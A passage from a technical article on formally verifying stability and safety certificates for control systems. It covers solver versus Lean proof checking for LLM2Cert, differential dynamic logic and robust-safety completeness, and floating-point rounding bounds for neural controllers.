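| Polynomial | 41 | 41 | 30 |
| Not polynomial | 40 | 18 | 34 |

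The solvers left 22 certificates unresolved, all for systems that are not polynomial. Raising the time limit for each obligation from 30 seconds to 15 minutes only increased the number of certificates they verified from 58 to 59. But when they succeeded, they took seconds, while Lean took 8 to 11 minutes on average.

The system uses Lean sparingly for this reason, which limits what the kernel has checked. Solvers closed 253 of the 296 obligations, including every obligation for 52 of the 81 systems, and those results depend on the solvers' code being correct. The separate run with Lean alone produced complete Lean proofs for 64 certificates, so a user willing to wait can often avoid this dependence.

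LLM2Cert also uses the original conditions, without adding a tolerance or excluding a region around the equilibrium. Under their own conditions, five earlier tools verified certificates for 19 of the 51 benchmark systems they could handle, but only 11 of those certificates met the original conditions. LLM2Cert verified certificates for 40 of the same 51 systems.

Its certificates, though, are short symbolic formulas rather than trained networks. The cosine proof works because someone can see which terms to group together. A network with 60 tanh neurons and arbitrary decimal weights has no such grouping. Its proof would more likely be a long tree of boxes, checked by a program proved correct in Lean, much as Desmartin and colleagues proved their checker correct in Imandra. Cao and colleagues cite recent Lean work that formalises neural networks and checks bounds for learned controllers.

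### Differential dynamic logic

KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Tan and Platzer used, is based on differential dynamic logic, whose formulas describe trajectories directly, for example "every trajectory of x' = p(x) that starts in I stays in S until time T". The proof therefore includes the step from inequalities to trajectories. A rule with a missing condition, such as the unsound ones described earlier, cannot be derived from the logic's axioms. KeYmaera X usually passes the remaining polynomial inequalities to an outside program such as Mathematica or Z3, so that part of the proof again depends on trusting a solver.

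Platzer and Qian (2026), in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, proved that this logic is complete for robust safety: whenever a system is robustly safe, a proof exists and an algorithm can find it. The result applies to polynomial dynamics, a bounded time T, and bounded sets I and S described by polynomial inequalities. Robust safety here has two parts:

- every state in I is in S,
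- every trajectory from I or its boundary is strictly inside S at all times after zero, up to T.

A trajectory may therefore start on the edge of the safe set, provided that it moves inwards at once. For example, suppose x' = v and v' = 1, starting at x = 0 and v = 0, and the safe set is x ≥ 0. At time t, x is t^2/2, so the system satisfies the newer definition. It fails an older definition, which requires safety under some small constant disturbance, because any constant push to the left makes x negative at first.

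One short proof can cover unlimited time if it allows the system to start on the edge of the safe region. Platzer and Qian give the example of a cart whose position x must stay between -2 and 2. Every half second, its controller picks a velocity between -1 and 1, and it must choose 1 when x ≤ -1 and -1 when x ≥ 1. If the cart starts a half second anywhere between -2 and 2, it ends that half second between -2 and 2, so the same argument applies to every later half second. The older completeness results did not allow this set of starting positions because it includes the edge x = -2.

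Close to time zero, the trajectory has no margin from the edge, so the proof uses exact algebra and a Taylor approximation of the trajectory. After that, the trajectory is a positive distance from the edge, and a sufficiently accurate numerical approximation is enough. For a chosen disturbance level, an accompanying algorithm either finds a proof or correctly reports that the system is not robustly safe at that level. The algorithm resembles a delta-complete solver, except that its positive answer comes with a proof and the disturbance acts on the motion itself.

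For neural certificates, the result is mostly of theoretical interest so far, because controllers built from tanh or ReLU neurons do not give polynomial dynamics and the theorem gives no useful bound on the algorithm's running time.

### The network that actually runs

All these proofs are about a network that computes with real numbers, but a robot's controller rounds after almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function.

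This matters for the controller, any observer, and any safety filter that evaluates B while the system runs. It usually doesn't matter for V, because V appears only in the proof and its stored weights are exact fractions that a checker can use without rounding.

A bound on the rounding error lets the user treat it as a disturbance. Suppose the dynamics are x' = f(x) + g(x)u with one input, π is the exact controller, and the computed output is always within e of π(x). It is then enough to prove

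∇V(x) · (f(x) + g(x)π(x)) + e|∇V(x) · g(x)| < 0.

Standard floating-point error analysis can provide the bound e. In single precision, one operation has a relative error of at most 2^-24, or about 6 × 10^-8. For a neuron with 64 inputs, the error in the weighted sum is at most about 64 times this, multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the terms. If that sum is 10, the error is at most about 0.00004. In half precision, where the relative error can reach 2^-11, the bound is about 0.3. The bound doesn't depend on the order of the additions, which can differ between processors.

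Later layers can magnify these errors, so the user has to carry the error bound through the whole network. This calculation can use the interval or linear bounds from the check, which already limit the neurons' values. It also needs an error bound for the library's tanh function, and the faulty sine function shows that the user should not simply assume such a bound holds.

The rounding error may not vanish at the equilibrium, because biases that cancel exactly in real arithmetic may cancel only approximately on a computer. In the earlier example, x' = x + u with u = -2x clipped to [-1, 1], an error of up to e in u means that V = x^2 is certain to fall only for e < |x| < 1 - e. With e = 0.00004, the certified region barely changes, but it has a tiny hole around the origin. With e = 0.3, V is certain to fall only for |x| between 0.3 and 0.7.
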